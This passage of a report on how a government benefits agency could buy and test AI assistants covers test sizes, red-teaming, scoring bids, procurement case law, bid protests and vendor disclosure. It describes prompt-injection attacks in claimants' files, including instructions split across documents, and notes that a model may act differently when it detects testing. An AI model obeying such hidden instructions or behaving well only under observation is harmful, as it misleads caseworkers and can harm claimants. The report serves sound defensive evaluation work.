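| The developer tested the supplied model for listed dangers before release | Probably linked, as part of production | Defensible if the agency's own test would miss those dangers |
| The developer applies its safety policy to each supplied version | Arguable, and stronger if the agency names the duties it wants | Arguable on the same basis |
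| The developer applies the policy to every model it builds | Probably barred as general corporate policy | Hard to defend without a statute or governmentwide rule |

### How many tests support a number

Under the agency's limit of two failures in 200, an assistant that obeys about 3% of all such files would still have a 5% chance of passing. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the agency needs a much larger test.

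Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, so the assistant handles each file correctly with probability 0.999. If the trials are independent, it gets through *n* files without a failure with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The agency wants this lucky result to happen no more than 5% of the time, which is the usual meaning of 95% confidence here:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

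It therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 3,000. Dividing three by the target rate gives nearly the same answer, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good products. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 fails only a third as often as the requirement allows, yet it would pass just 37% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures can protect the agency equally well while giving the bidder a fairer chance.

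| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 65% | 97% |

Running 3,000 queries costs little, but preparing and judging them takes a lot of labor. If each one takes ten minutes, one person would need 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks. If five bidders each had to build their own test, they would spend 2,500 hours in total, and the agency could not fairly compare the results. A large developer could absorb that work, but a small one might not bid. It makes more sense for the agency to build one test, ideally with other agencies that need the same thing.

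Automatic grading saves time but adds errors. A grader that wrongly marks one correct answer in 1,000 as a failure would, on average, give a perfect assistant three failures in 3,000 trials. People would have to review every reported failure and a sample of the passes, because a grader that misses failures would make a product look better than it is.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the agency takes 30 tricks and rewrites each one 100 times, it has 3,000 files but perhaps not much more than 30 independent trials. In the worst case, where an assistant either resists every version of a trick or falls for all of them, a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate across tricks of that kind is below about 10%.

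Adaptive attackers cause a deeper problem, because they change their attacks according to how the assistant responds rather than picking files at random. Even if each attempt independently had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could then reuse the successful file or share it with other claimants. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

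A fixed set of files therefore works well for measuring ordinary reliability and resistance to known attacks, but not resistance to a determined attacker. To test that, the agency could give skilled testers the same access to each assistant and, say, 40 hours with each. A bidder would fail if the testers found a repeatable way to make its assistant change a recommendation. This test would show how much effort an attack took, but it would not give a failure rate. Equal treatment is harder here because testers learn from the first product they attack. The agency could use separate teams of similar skill, or have one team retest the earlier products at the end using what it has learned.

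### Publishing the test without giving it away

Bidders need to know what the agency will test, but vendors that see all 200 test files can train their assistants on them. If the agency reveals nothing, a losing bidder can reasonably ask whether officials chose the files to favour another bidder.

The agency can usually publish the rules and keep the test files secret. The solicitation would describe the kinds of attack, the number of files, the definition of a failure and the pass mark, and include perhaps ten examples. EU case law offers some support. In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a buyer need not publish its detailed method for evaluating bids, provided the method does not change the published criteria or their weights. That case concerned scoring, so a buyer with a pass-or-fail test should disclose more detail. A category such as "other attacks" would probably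 be too vague.

An agency that keeps files secret must also be able to prove afterwards that it treated bidders fairly. Before bids arrive, it can lodge the files with an independent laboratory and publish their cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered a file. If a bidder later alleges favouritism, the agency can show that it used the same files for everyone and chose them before it knew who would bid. In a US bid protest, the GAO can let the parties' approved lawyers see confidential material that their clients may not see.

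Running the test can leak the files. Most vendors run their assistants on their own or a cloud company's servers, which may log every document the agency submits. Several bidders may use the same underlying model, so its developer could see the files during one bidder's test and prepare for the next. The agency should test all bids within a day or two, forbid vendors and their suppliers to keep the files or train on them, and assume that it cannot reuse the set. Retests under the contract will need new material, which the agency should budget for from the start.

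### When a new risk appears after publication

Suppose that three weeks after publication, researchers describe an attack that splits an instruction across several documents in a claimant's file, so that each document looks harmless alone. The agency's test would miss this attack because it uses only single documents.

If bids have not yet arrived, the agency should usually amend the solicitation to add the new attack category. When EU buyers make significant changes, Article 47 requires them to extend the deadline in proportion to the importance of the change. An extra two or three weeks might be enough to test and adjust a filter, but a vendor that has to redesign how its assistant reads a whole file would need longer.

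An amendment can change a solicitation only so much. In the EU, a change that would have attracted other bidders or made the contract materially different requires a new procedure. Similarly, a US agency should cancel the solicitation and start again if a change is so large that more firms would probably have competed had they known about it. Adding one kind of document attack seems safely within these limits, but turning an assistant that drafts letters into one that decides claims would require a new procurement.

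If an agency's procedure does not let it revise the requirement after bids arrive, it must either cancel the solicitation or proceed with the published test. It may not reject the leading bid for failing a test it never announced, however serious the fault.

The agency can reasonably proceed if the new attack would do limited harm and the solicitation already obliges the winner to test for new attacks and repair what it finds. Without such a term, the agency would have to negotiate a fix after signing the contract, when the law restricts changes to it. If the attack could expose claimants' files or stop payments, and limiting the system's permissions would not contain it, cancelling is the better choice, even though it may delay the purchase by several months.

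The agency can make this choice easier by planning for it in the original solicitation. For example, it could reserve the right to add up to two attack categories, each involving instructions in claimants' documents, if it notifies every bidder at least 15 working days before the test. Bidders could then price the extra work, and the agency could respond to the split-document attack without rewriting its requirement. The reservation must be this narrow because a general right to add any test the agency later considers important would recreate the uncertainty that undid North Holland's coffee tender.

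## Scoring bids on safety

The benefits agency largely decided how much extra a safer assistant is worth when it chose an award method and printed it in the solicitation, before it tested how often each assistant failed. The same two bids can produce different winners under different methods.

### Two bids under a weighted score

Suppose the agency scores resistance to hidden instructions instead of rejecting every assistant that fails more than twice. It gives 40 points for price, 10 for safety and 50 for other qualities, such as the clarity of the letters the assistant drafts. The cheapest bid earns all 40 price points, and any other bid earns 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. For safety, an assistant starts with 10 points and loses half a point for each of the 200 doctored files that fools it.

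Bidder A asks for €1.0 million, and its assistant fails twice, so it gets 90% of the safety points. Bidder B asks for €0.8 million, and its assistant fails 14 times, so it gets 30%. They score equally on other quality criteria, so those points don't affect which bid wins.

A: 40 × 0.8 / 1.0 + 9 = 41

B: 40 × 0.8 / 0.8 + 3 = 43

B wins by two points because A leads by six points on safety but trails by eight on price. If the agency keeps price at 40 points and moves points from other quality to safety, A's safety lead is 0.6 times the safety weight, so A wins once safety carries more than about 13.3 points (8 / 0.6).

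The formula also puts a price on safety. With 10 points for safety, A would tie with B if A cut its bid to about €941,000, so the agency is in effect willing to pay about €141,000 more for an assistant that fails twice rather than 14 times. Officials can calculate this premium before they publish the weights and ask themselves whether they would defend it to a claimant.

The scale for converting failures into points matters as much as the weight. If the agency scored the share of files each assistant handled correctly, A would get 99% and B 93%. A's lead would shrink to 0.6 points out of 10, although B's assistant failed seven times as often, and A could not win at any safety weight while price kept its 40 points. A scale that runs from the best plausible result to the worst tolerable one avoids this problem, but it gives chance differences more effect on the score. Two identical assistants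 that each obey 2% of doctored files on average would differ by at least four failures in about one comparison in five. Four failures are worth two points, which is B's winning margin, so a close result is a reason to plan for a larger test.

Even a rejected bid can affect the ranking. Suppose a third bidder offers €0.4 million but misses a mandatory requirement. If its price still counts as the lowest, A gets 16 points for price and B gets 20, so A now beats B by two points. The solicitation should say that only acceptable bids set the lowest price.

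### Thresholds, lowest price and tradeoffs

A 50% minimum on safety would exclude B and leave A the winner. But A could still lose to a rival that barely meets the minimum. A bidder with ten failures and a price of €0.7 million would pass and easily outscore A.

American agencies sometimes use a lowest-price technically acceptable award, in which the cheapest proposal that meets the published minimums wins. A vendor that spends more on safety than the minimums require raises its price and gets no credit for the extra safety. The method suits simple requirements, such as a ban on an AI assistant changing payment records, but not risks where fewer failures are always better. In section 880 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, Congress told civilian agencies to avoid the method, as far as practicable, for purchases that are mainly for services such as information technology or cybersecurity.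 A plain software licence may not count as a service.

In a US best-value tradeoff, the agency may pay more for a better proposal. The agency lists the evaluation factors in the solicitation and states whether the non-price factors together matter significantly more than price, about as much, or significantly less. Evaluators usually record strengths and weaknesses and give ratings such as "good" or "acceptable". An official then decides whether the better proposal justifies its higher price, and writes down why.

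To compare A and B, that official could start by estimating the harm. If claimants submit 1,000 doctored files a year and the test results hold, B's assistant would obey 70 of them and A's would obey 10. A costs 200,000 more over a two-year contract, or 100,000 a year, which is about 1,670 for each manipulated recommendation it prevents. That looks cheap if a manipulated recommendation usually leads to a wrong payment, and expensive if caseworkers catch nearly all of them. The tradeoff lets the official take such facts into account, which a points formula cannot do. It also lets an official who cares little about safety choose B and give a reasonable explanation.

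Article 67 of the 2014 Directive also lets EU buyers fix the price and have bidders compete on quality alone. If the agency fixed the price at €1.0 million, B could no longer win by being cheaper and would have to spend some of the money on a better assistant.

| Award rule | Bidder A | Bidder B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 points for price, 10 for safety | 41 | 43 | B |
| 40 for price, 15 for safety | 45.5 | 44.5 | A |
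| 40 for price, 10 for safety, with a 50% safety minimum | 49, as the cheapest acceptable bid | Excluded | A |
| Lowest price among assistants with at most 20 failures | Acceptable | Acceptable and cheaper | B |
| US best-value tradeoff | Safer | Cheaper | Depends on the official's reasoned judgement |
| Fixed price, 10 points for safety | 9 | 3 | A, unless B improves |

All scores leave out the equal points for other quality.

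A criterion worth only 10 points can still be a genuine part of the evaluation. KPMG Law describes a German procurement chamber's decision on a construction tender that gave price 90% of the score and technical value 10%. The chamber found that the 10% was more than a token because bidders had to explain how they would carry out the work. It distinguished the tender from an earlier case before the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court, in which price had carried 95%.

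The European Commission's proposed 30% minimum for quality would not guarantee any points for AI safety. The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* reports that quality would include environmental and social factors, innovation, security, resilience and a preference for European suppliers. The Commission says buyers would have full discretion over which of these to use. In *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), Clifford Chance expects the minimum to change smaller purchases most, since large ones usually score quality already, and thinks the provision could well be revised. The Commission's internal scrutiny board gave the draft a negative opinion in April 2026 and a positive one, with reservations, in June.

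### The Austrian electricity case

EU law gives the agency wide freedom to decide how many points safety is worth, but much less freedom to score a claim it cannot check. The main authority is *EVN and Wienstrom*, a 2003 case about renewable electricity, reprinted in *Public Procurement* (Gjørtler, 2007), a compendium for law students.

In March 2001 Austria invited bids to supply electricity to its federal offices in Carinthia for two years. Price counted for 55% of the score and "energy produced from renewable energy sources" for 45%. The offices used about 22.5 gigawatt hours a year. Every bidder had to show that it could supply at least that much renewable electricity to its customers, and its renewable energy points depended on how much more it could supply.

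Austria acknowledged in the tender documents that, for technical reasons, no supplier could guarantee that the electricity reaching a particular customer came from renewable sources. It also did not require the supplier to prove where its electricity came from, relying instead on the supplier's promise, backed by a right to terminate the contract and claim punitive damages.

Austria received four bids. A group led by the regional utility KELAG said it could supply 3,406 gigawatt hours of renewable electricity, about 150 times what the offices would use, and got the most points on both criteria. EVN and Wienstrom, which bid together, asked the highest price, gave no total for their renewable supply, and came last on both criteria. They had already told Austria that they considered the renewable criterion unlawful, and they took the case to Austria's procurement review body, which referred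 questions to the Court of Justice.

The Court saw no objection to giving a 45% weight to a benefit without direct economic value to the buyer. It reasoned that buyers may choose their criteria and weights as long as these allow an overall evaluation of the bids, and it pointed to the importance of limiting climate change. By the same reasoning, a 45% weight for safety could be lawful when a government buys a system whose failures would seriously harm people.

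The Court still found the criterion unlawful. Austria had admitted that it was technically unable to verify where its electricity came from, and it had not asked bidders for proof of their supply contracts. The Court reasoned that equal treatment requires a buyer to apply its criteria objectively and uniformly, which it cannot do without an effective way to check bidders' claims. A criterion therefore breaks EU law if the buyer sets no requirements that make checking possible. Austria's right to punitive damages did not change the result, which makes sense because a penalty is little use to a buyer that cannot detect the breach.

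The criterion also failed because it awarded points for electricity supplied to other customers. The Court left the Austrian review body to decide whether the failure to specify a supply period had also made the criterion too unclear. Finally, the Court held that if a review body annuls an award criterion, the buyer must cancel the tender, because continuing without that criterion would change the rules after bidders had priced their offers. One unverifiable safety criterion could therefore force an agency with a tight deadline to cancel the entire tender, and even the lowest-scoring bidder could bring the challenge.

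### Scoring "aligned" and "robust"

Article 67(4) of the 2014 Directive codified this reasoning as a duty to verify bidders' claims. The agency could ask for the logs behind a claimed result and rerun 50 of the cases, then rerun the whole test if the sample disagrees with the claim. It need not repeat every test a vendor reports.

Suppose the agency offers ten points for an assistant that is "aligned". Developers use the word for a model that reliably pursues the goals its designers or users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. The agency cannot observe that directly. A vendor can show that its model behaved well in thousands of trials, but a model might behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. The evaluators would therefore be scoring how convincingly each vendor wrote about alignment, and the criterion looks vulnerable under Article 67(4) for much the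 same reason as Austria's.

The agency can score narrower behaviour. It could give the assistant 100 cases in which the answer that looks most helpful would hide a problem from the caseworker, such as a summary that leaves out a missed deadline, and count how often the assistant mentions the problem. The count is weak evidence of the model's general goals, but bidders can reproduce it and dispute it.

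"Robust" is easier to make testable because the agency can list what the assistant should withstand, such as spelling mistakes, poor scans and hidden instructions, and test each one. No test can show that an assistant is robust against all attacks, because the next attack might succeed even if every earlier one failed. The agency could instead score how many of 40 listed attacks succeed, or how long a skilled team needs to find one that works.

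EU law is much better at excluding criteria that buyers cannot check than criteria that do not achieve their objective. In the Austrian judgment, the Court said a criterion is not unlawful merely because it may fail to achieve its objective, so scoring renewable electricity was acceptable even if it did not increase the amount generated. The agency could likewise give points for the number of staff with a safety certificate and verify every certificate, without any evidence that the certificates make the assistant safer.

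### Testing products during the competition

Because the agency has to verify what it scores, it has good reason to have its own staff try the products before the award, most simply in a demonstration. Vendors rehearse the questions their product answers well, so caseworkers should type the questions themselves, using the same tasks for every bidder and including some that no vendor has seen. A demonstration can show whether a tired caseworker would notice the assistant's warnings, but it covers too few cases to estimate how often the assistant fails.

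A sandbox is an isolated copy of the agency's computer system, filled with invented claimants' records. Officials can use it to see what an assistant does as well as what it writes. If a hidden instruction tells the assistant to open another claimant's record, the logs will show whether it tried. The work of connecting a product to the sandbox may put off small vendors, so the agency could limit this stage to two or three finalists and pay each the same fixed sum. Each should get the same time and the same help from the agency's engineers.

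For awarding points, a common test set is usually best because every assistant faces the same files. But language models can answer the same file differently on different runs, so the agency should say beforehand how many times it will run each file and how it will count mixed results. If an assistant obeys the hidden text in one run out of five, averaging the runs gives a fifth of a failure, while counting the worst run gives a whole one. The worst run seems the better measure for an attack that a claimant can repeat, and the average for ordinary errors. The agency should also decide beforehand whether a bidder gets another try if its service goes down during the test.

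The records should let someone who did not take part in the evaluation reconstruct the score. They should include the exact version and settings of each assistant, and every file, answer and system log. Evaluators should write down their own marks and reasons before they discuss them, and then explain any change. The records should keep these individual marks as well as the agreed score, so that a reviewer can see where evaluators disagreed and why, for example, a seven became a four.

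Article 84 of the EU Directive requires buyers to keep, for at least three years after the award, enough documentation to justify their decisions. In Britain, the Procurement Act requires a buyer to send an assessment summary to each bidder whose tender it assessed. US agencies have a practical reason to record their reasoning early, since the GAO gives little weight to explanations an agency first produces in response to a protest.

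### How losing bidders attack a score

In a protest, the losing bidder usually argues that the agency did not follow its own solicitation. Evaluators may consider matters that the published criteria reasonably cover, but they may not add new criteria. Suppose the agency scores resistance to hidden instructions, and an evaluator takes off a point because the developer recently leaked some customers' emails. The leak may be a legitimate concern, but the bidder can argue that the agency used an unstated criterion.

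Live tests carry a particular risk of unequal treatment. If officials rerun one bidder's test after a network fault but refuse another bidder the same chance, the second bidder has a strong complaint, even if its AI assistant would probably have failed again. A bidder can also challenge a score that the record does not support, such as nine out of ten for a "mature approach to safety" with no notes on what the evaluators found mature.

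In the United States, the protester must also show that the error hurt its chances. A lost by two points, so it would need to show that evaluators missed at least four failures by B's assistant, which would tie the scores, or made another mistake of similar size. A narrow margin therefore makes it more likely that a protest over a small testing error will succeed.

In 2024, the technology supplier ATP Gov protested after the Air Force relaxed a mandatory requirement for a rival bidder. According to GAO (2025), the Air Force was buying portable satellite terminals that needed a certificate to use a military network. A prospective bidder asked whether the terminals had to be certified when bids arrived, and the Air Force answered "Yes." ATP offered a certified terminal for $300.2 million. The Air Force chose a rival's $180.2 million offer and let the rival modify its terminal and get it recertified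 later.

The GAO upheld the protest. ATP said it would have offered a different and more capable terminal had it known that certification could wait. The GAO concluded that the Air Force could have had more effective competition by stating its actual needs. The same could happen to an agency that demands a completed red-team report with each bid and then lets the cheapest vendor finish its report after signing. The agency would put vendors that took the requirement seriously at a disadvantage, and miss any better offers they held back because of it.

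ATP gained little from winning its protest. The rival was already performing the contract because ATP had filed too late to trigger an automatic stay. The Air Force agreed to pay ATP's protest costs but refused to evaluate the bids again, citing cost, delay and national security. Such refusals are rare. According to GAO, this was the only one in fiscal 2025, and agencies fully followed all of its recommendations in fiscal 2026.

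In one of the best-known US protests over an AI purchase, Percipient.ai, which sells computer vision software, complained that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and its contractor had not properly considered its commercial product. In 2025 the full Federal Circuit ruled that the company could not bring the case because it was not an actual or prospective bidder for the contract, so the case never reached the quality of the product. An AI developer that sells only through a main contractor may therefore be unable to challenge the purchase, even if its model was poorly tested.

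### Whether fear of protests favours paperwork

Officials who fear bid protests may score bidders' documents instead of testing their systems, and accept that documents reveal less about safety. An evaluator can check in a minute whether a bidder has a written incident policy, and a second evaluator will agree. A red-team exercise produces disputed failures, outages and expert judgements, all of which a losing bidder's lawyer can question.

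Judging by the raw numbers, that fear looks exaggerated. The GAO received 1,688 cases across all federal procurement in fiscal 2025, including 1,617 protests. It decided 380 cases on their merits and upheld 53, or 14%. *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025) reports that filings have fallen 39% since their 2016 peak. Arena and colleagues (2018), in a RAND study of defence purchases, found that bidders protested fewer than 0.3% of contracts.

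Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes the latest fall in protests mainly to a drop in contract awards, so bidders may be no less willing to protest. SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* notes that the GAO's statistics exclude protests at the Court of Federal Claims, which rose. The 0.3% figure also covers many purchases too small to justify the legal fees of a protest. A large AI contract with several disappointed bidders is probably more likely to be protested.

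The 14% also understates how often protesters get something. In fiscal 2025 the GAO's "effectiveness rate", which counts both upheld protests and cases where the agency took corrective action, was 52%. Only 53 protests were upheld, so most of that relief must have come from agencies that acted before a decision. About half of protests therefore lead to more work for officials. Timely protests can also delay a contract while the GAO takes up to 100 days to decide.

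Protests might be rare because buyers already choose criteria that nobody can easily attack, so a low protest rate does not show that officials are unafraid. Edwards's account of contracting officers reading their comments to bidders from a memorandum suggests that at least some buyers change their behaviour to avoid disputes. But the protest figures don't measure how many buyers give up a useful test for this reason, and the GAO notes that agencies do not have to explain why they take corrective action. Lack of technical staff and time would also lead to paper criteria, even if nobody ever protested.

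Fear of protests probably does influence agencies, but it is a weak reason to avoid testing. The GAO's most common reason for upholding protests in fiscal 2025 was an unreasonable technical evaluation, and evaluators can make that error as easily when scoring an essay as when testing a live product. An agency that runs the same 200 files through every assistant and keeps the answers can show a losing bidder which files its product failed on, whereas an agency that gives a vendor's safety essay seven out of ten has to defend its evaluators' impressions.

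## What vendor documents and certificates prove

Even an agency that plans to test every assistant itself will ask for the vendors' paperwork first, because asking takes little effort, every bidder can answer the same questions, and officials can show a losing bidder exactly which answer was missing. Sometimes paperwork is the only evidence a buyer can get before signing a contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study of seven US local governments, found that cities had to sign contracts before they could use AI systems that vendors kept behind a paywall.

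What vendor documents and certificates prove depends on who examined what. A vendor's own description mostly shows what the vendor is willing to formally claim. A certificate adds an outsider's judgement, but the outsider may have checked only the company's procedures or data security, without testing the product.

### What each document covers

A model card is a developer's short description of a model, covering its intended use, test results and known limits. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Leading developers publish system cards with major releases, and these cards often include results from tests for dangerous capabilities. A system card can help the benefits agency find out whether the developer tested the supplied model before releasing it. But the bidder has usually added its own instructions, search tool and filters, and the developer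 probably never tested that combination.

In an impact assessment, officials or vendors work out whom a system could harm and how, which helps an agency decide what to test. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor checked how a company manages AI risks against an international standard. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. US federal policy and the EU AI Act add other documents.

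| Document | Who examines what | What it can support | What it leaves open about the benefits assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model or system card | The developer tests its own model | Performance and resistance to attack, for the developer's version | How the bidder's finished product behaves |
| Questionnaire | Nobody, unless the buyer follows up | A record of data sources, limits and updates | Whether the answers are true |
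| Impact assessment | The agency or vendor considers possible harms | The choice of what to test | How often those harms occur |
| Management-system certificate | An auditor examines the company's procedures | The developer's own conduct | Whether good procedures led to a good product |
| Third-party security assessment | An assessor examines security controls | Protection of claimants' data | Whether the advice is correct, and how often hidden text succeeds |

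Officials should also check whose certificate it is. A reseller may attach one that covers only the cloud company hosting the assistant.

### How vendors fill in a questionnaire

Some of the best evidence on questionnaires comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, the city's staff started the coalition after vendors hesitated to answer questions about privacy and data use, and other governments reported the same problem. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023, and by August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies.

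The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. Vendors describe their training data, tests, current performance, and the conditions in which the product does badly, and say whether a customer may stay on an older model after an update. No question deals with deliberate attacks, and the one headed "Robustness" covers only outliers and whether staff corrections feed back into the system. The benefits agency might therefore learn nothing about hidden instructions, even from a complete and accurate FactSheet.

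Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers with expertise in evaluating AI separately scored each FactSheet on four subjects, from 1 for little or no relevant information to 3 for substantive disclosure, then settled disagreements by discussion. The team took the scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, and matched each subject to the questions most likely to cover it. They also coded the wording of the answers and interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten public officials, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

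Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle one and seven the top one. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 reported no results (the paper elsewhere gives 22 with the lowest score), although 18 of them mentioned a metric. No vendor earned the top score, and none reported a result on a public dataset that an outsider could have used to check it. Most also got the lowest score on governance, and some left that field blank or supplied a broken link.

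Even the answers with numbers were hard to use. The vendor of an office chatbot reported 79.5% precision, by which it meant the share of answers that were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90%. It did not explain how it measured this. If the figure came from 200 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 85%. If it came from 44 questions, the range would be about 66% to 89%. Either way, the benefits agency would not know whether the questions resembled its own.

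Kuehnert and colleagues give many examples of promotional answers, but did not count them. One vendor promised "always-available, tireless, and patient support". Another answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. A buyer might well want to know that figure, but it doesn't show how many of the reports contained errors.

The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worried that competitors would read whatever they disclosed. Firms that built on another company's model often could not describe its training data because the developer had not disclosed it. Officials wanted evidence that a system was safe and suited their needs, but they and the vendors acknowledged that many agencies lack the expertise to interpret detailed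 answers.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that officials should use a FactSheet to start a conversation with a vendor and look to audits, pilots and tests for evidence of quality. They also advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on FactSheets alone. TechBetter's *New research*, a co-author's summary of the study, suggests that agencies judge a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start that conversation. This advice works well during market research but is harder to follow in an EU open procedure, which leaves little room for conversation once bids are in.

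The study measured how much vendors disclosed, so a low score does not mean that a product was unsafe. The scale was not designed for this form, and matching it to the questions differently could change the counts. The sample may also overstate how much the industry discloses, since these vendors had chosen to work with a coalition that promotes disclosure. Vendors might disclose more in a confidential bid than in a public registry, but the seven-city study gives some reason to doubt that they would disclose much more. Its interviewees said some vendors cited intellectual property in refusing to answer AI questions in a tender, and others would not break down their products' accuracy by demographic group.

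### Why checklists need experts

Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Procurement Checklists* that vendors can pass an assessment with answers that are merely plausible. They examined Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, and spoke to officials who had seen the checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They concluded that a checklist can remind an expert what to examine, but a generalist official cannot use it to do the expert's job, just as a passenger cannot fly a plane by following the pilot's checklist.

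To test the Forum's checklist, a Harvard research group looked for ways to comply with its text while defeating its purpose. Most of the group's ideas relied on reading a requirement narrowly. A vendor could avoid a transparency requirement by claiming that its algorithm was too complex to explain, and an official might not know that a simpler model can sometimes work just as well.

Equal accuracy can also hide discrimination. Suppose the benefits assistant gives wrong advice on 50 of 1,000 files from English speakers and 50 of 1,000 from Spanish speakers. The vendor could truthfully report equal accuracy even if most errors in the English files favoured the claimant and most errors in the Spanish files led to a wrongful refusal. An expert would ask how many errors in each group went against the claimant.

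Some AI purchases never go through a checklist. One official told Zick and colleagues about a welfare case-management system in which AI decided the order in which caseworkers saw claims. The agency had not set out to buy AI, so its AI rules did not apply. Cheap purchases and systems that governments build themselves can also fall outside these rules. An agency could close part of this gap by asking every software bidder whether its product contains AI and what that AI does.

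The FactSheet study suggests that more experts would not be enough unless buyers can also get informative answers from vendors. Its two scorers were experts, but most answers contained too little information for them to judge how well the products worked. Zick and colleagues also wanted governments to publish as much as possible about training data, performance and monitoring, because even a good expert can miss failures that affect a small group. But the vendors interviewed for the FactSheet study said the prospect of publication made them more guarded.

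### What a bidder may keep secret

Neither EU nor US procurement law gives bidders a general right to withhold information from the agency when the solicitation lawfully requires it. The confidentiality rules mainly limit what the agency may disclose to others. A bidder can refuse to answer, but the agency can then reject the bid or score it lower, depending on the solicitation.

How firmly a buyer responds depends on its internal rules. In one of the seven cities, a vendor told the IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". That answer was unacceptable under city policy, so the director did not buy the product. In other cities, the officials who reviewed AI could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

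Rivals and the public see much less than the buyer. Article 21 of the EU's 2014 Directive generally forbids a buyer to disclose information that a bidder has designated as confidential, including trade secrets. But in *Klaipėdos regiono atliekų tvarkymo centras* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a buyer may not simply accept that designation, and that the bidder has to show that the information is confidential. If a rival asks for the information, the buyer should, as far as possible, provide its essential content in neutral form.

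In the United States, federal law bars agencies from releasing a competitive proposal under the Freedom of Information Act unless the contract incorporates it. A separate exemption protects confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that this exemption covers at least information that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. State laws govern state and city records, so a vendor selling to many local governments faces many different rules. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed". That overstates the risk for federal bids, but these protections don't cover a FactSheet in a public registry.

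Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes. If a vendor reports 90% accuracy on a private dataset, a researcher or a claimants' organisation cannot check whether that dataset included people with irregular incomes or poor English.

The agency can reduce this problem by stating in the solicitation which results it will publish. It could disclose which version it tested, the number and types of files, the failures of each type and the product's known limits, while keeping the vendor's internal instructions and filter design confidential. Outsiders could then question the test without seeing how the vendor built its defences. Some vendors would object to having their failure counts published, but they would know the condition before they bid.

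### When the vendor pays the assessor

The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that one security review of a cloud service could count for every agency. The cloud company hires and pays an outside assessor, whose report goes to government reviewers. An assessor that is hard on its client may lose the next contract.

In March 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on the assessment of Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted in 2020 that they could not get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they would not put in their official reports. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully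 vet, and Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. Microsoft says it always responded to requests and knew of no such back channel.

FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where Microsoft's GCC High encrypted data as it moved between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have them, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. A new team resumed the work in 2024 but got through only two of the system's many services. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High in December 2024 anyway, largely because agencies were already using it, and attached a report warning of unknown risks. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that its products meet federal requirements.

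The account of what the assessors admitted comes mainly from one anonymous reviewer. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and says assessors should record problems as formal findings. But FedRAMP invited confidential criticism, which it would have had little reason to do if it had trusted the official reports to include everything.

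Changing who pays the assessor would probably not have been enough in this case. FedRAMP's reviewers did not work for Microsoft, and their findings were damning, yet FedRAMP still authorised the product. Agencies had been allowed to use it during the review, so refusing authorisation would have disrupted their work. The benefits agency should therefore finish its assessment before caseworkers depend on the assistant. It should also choose the assessor itself, even if the vendor pays, and require a list of everything the assessor could not examine.

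The threat of prosecution may also deter lies, but it does little to deter vague claims such as "high accuracy". In a separate case, the Justice Department charged a former Accenture employee with misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security and hiding its flaws from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

In April 2026, ProPublica argued that the paid assessors now matter even more, including for AI tools, because FedRAMP has lost funding and staff, with about two dozen employees left. The General Services Administration said the program had stronger oversight than before, but told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". It sees FedRAMP's job as giving agencies enough information to decide for themselves.

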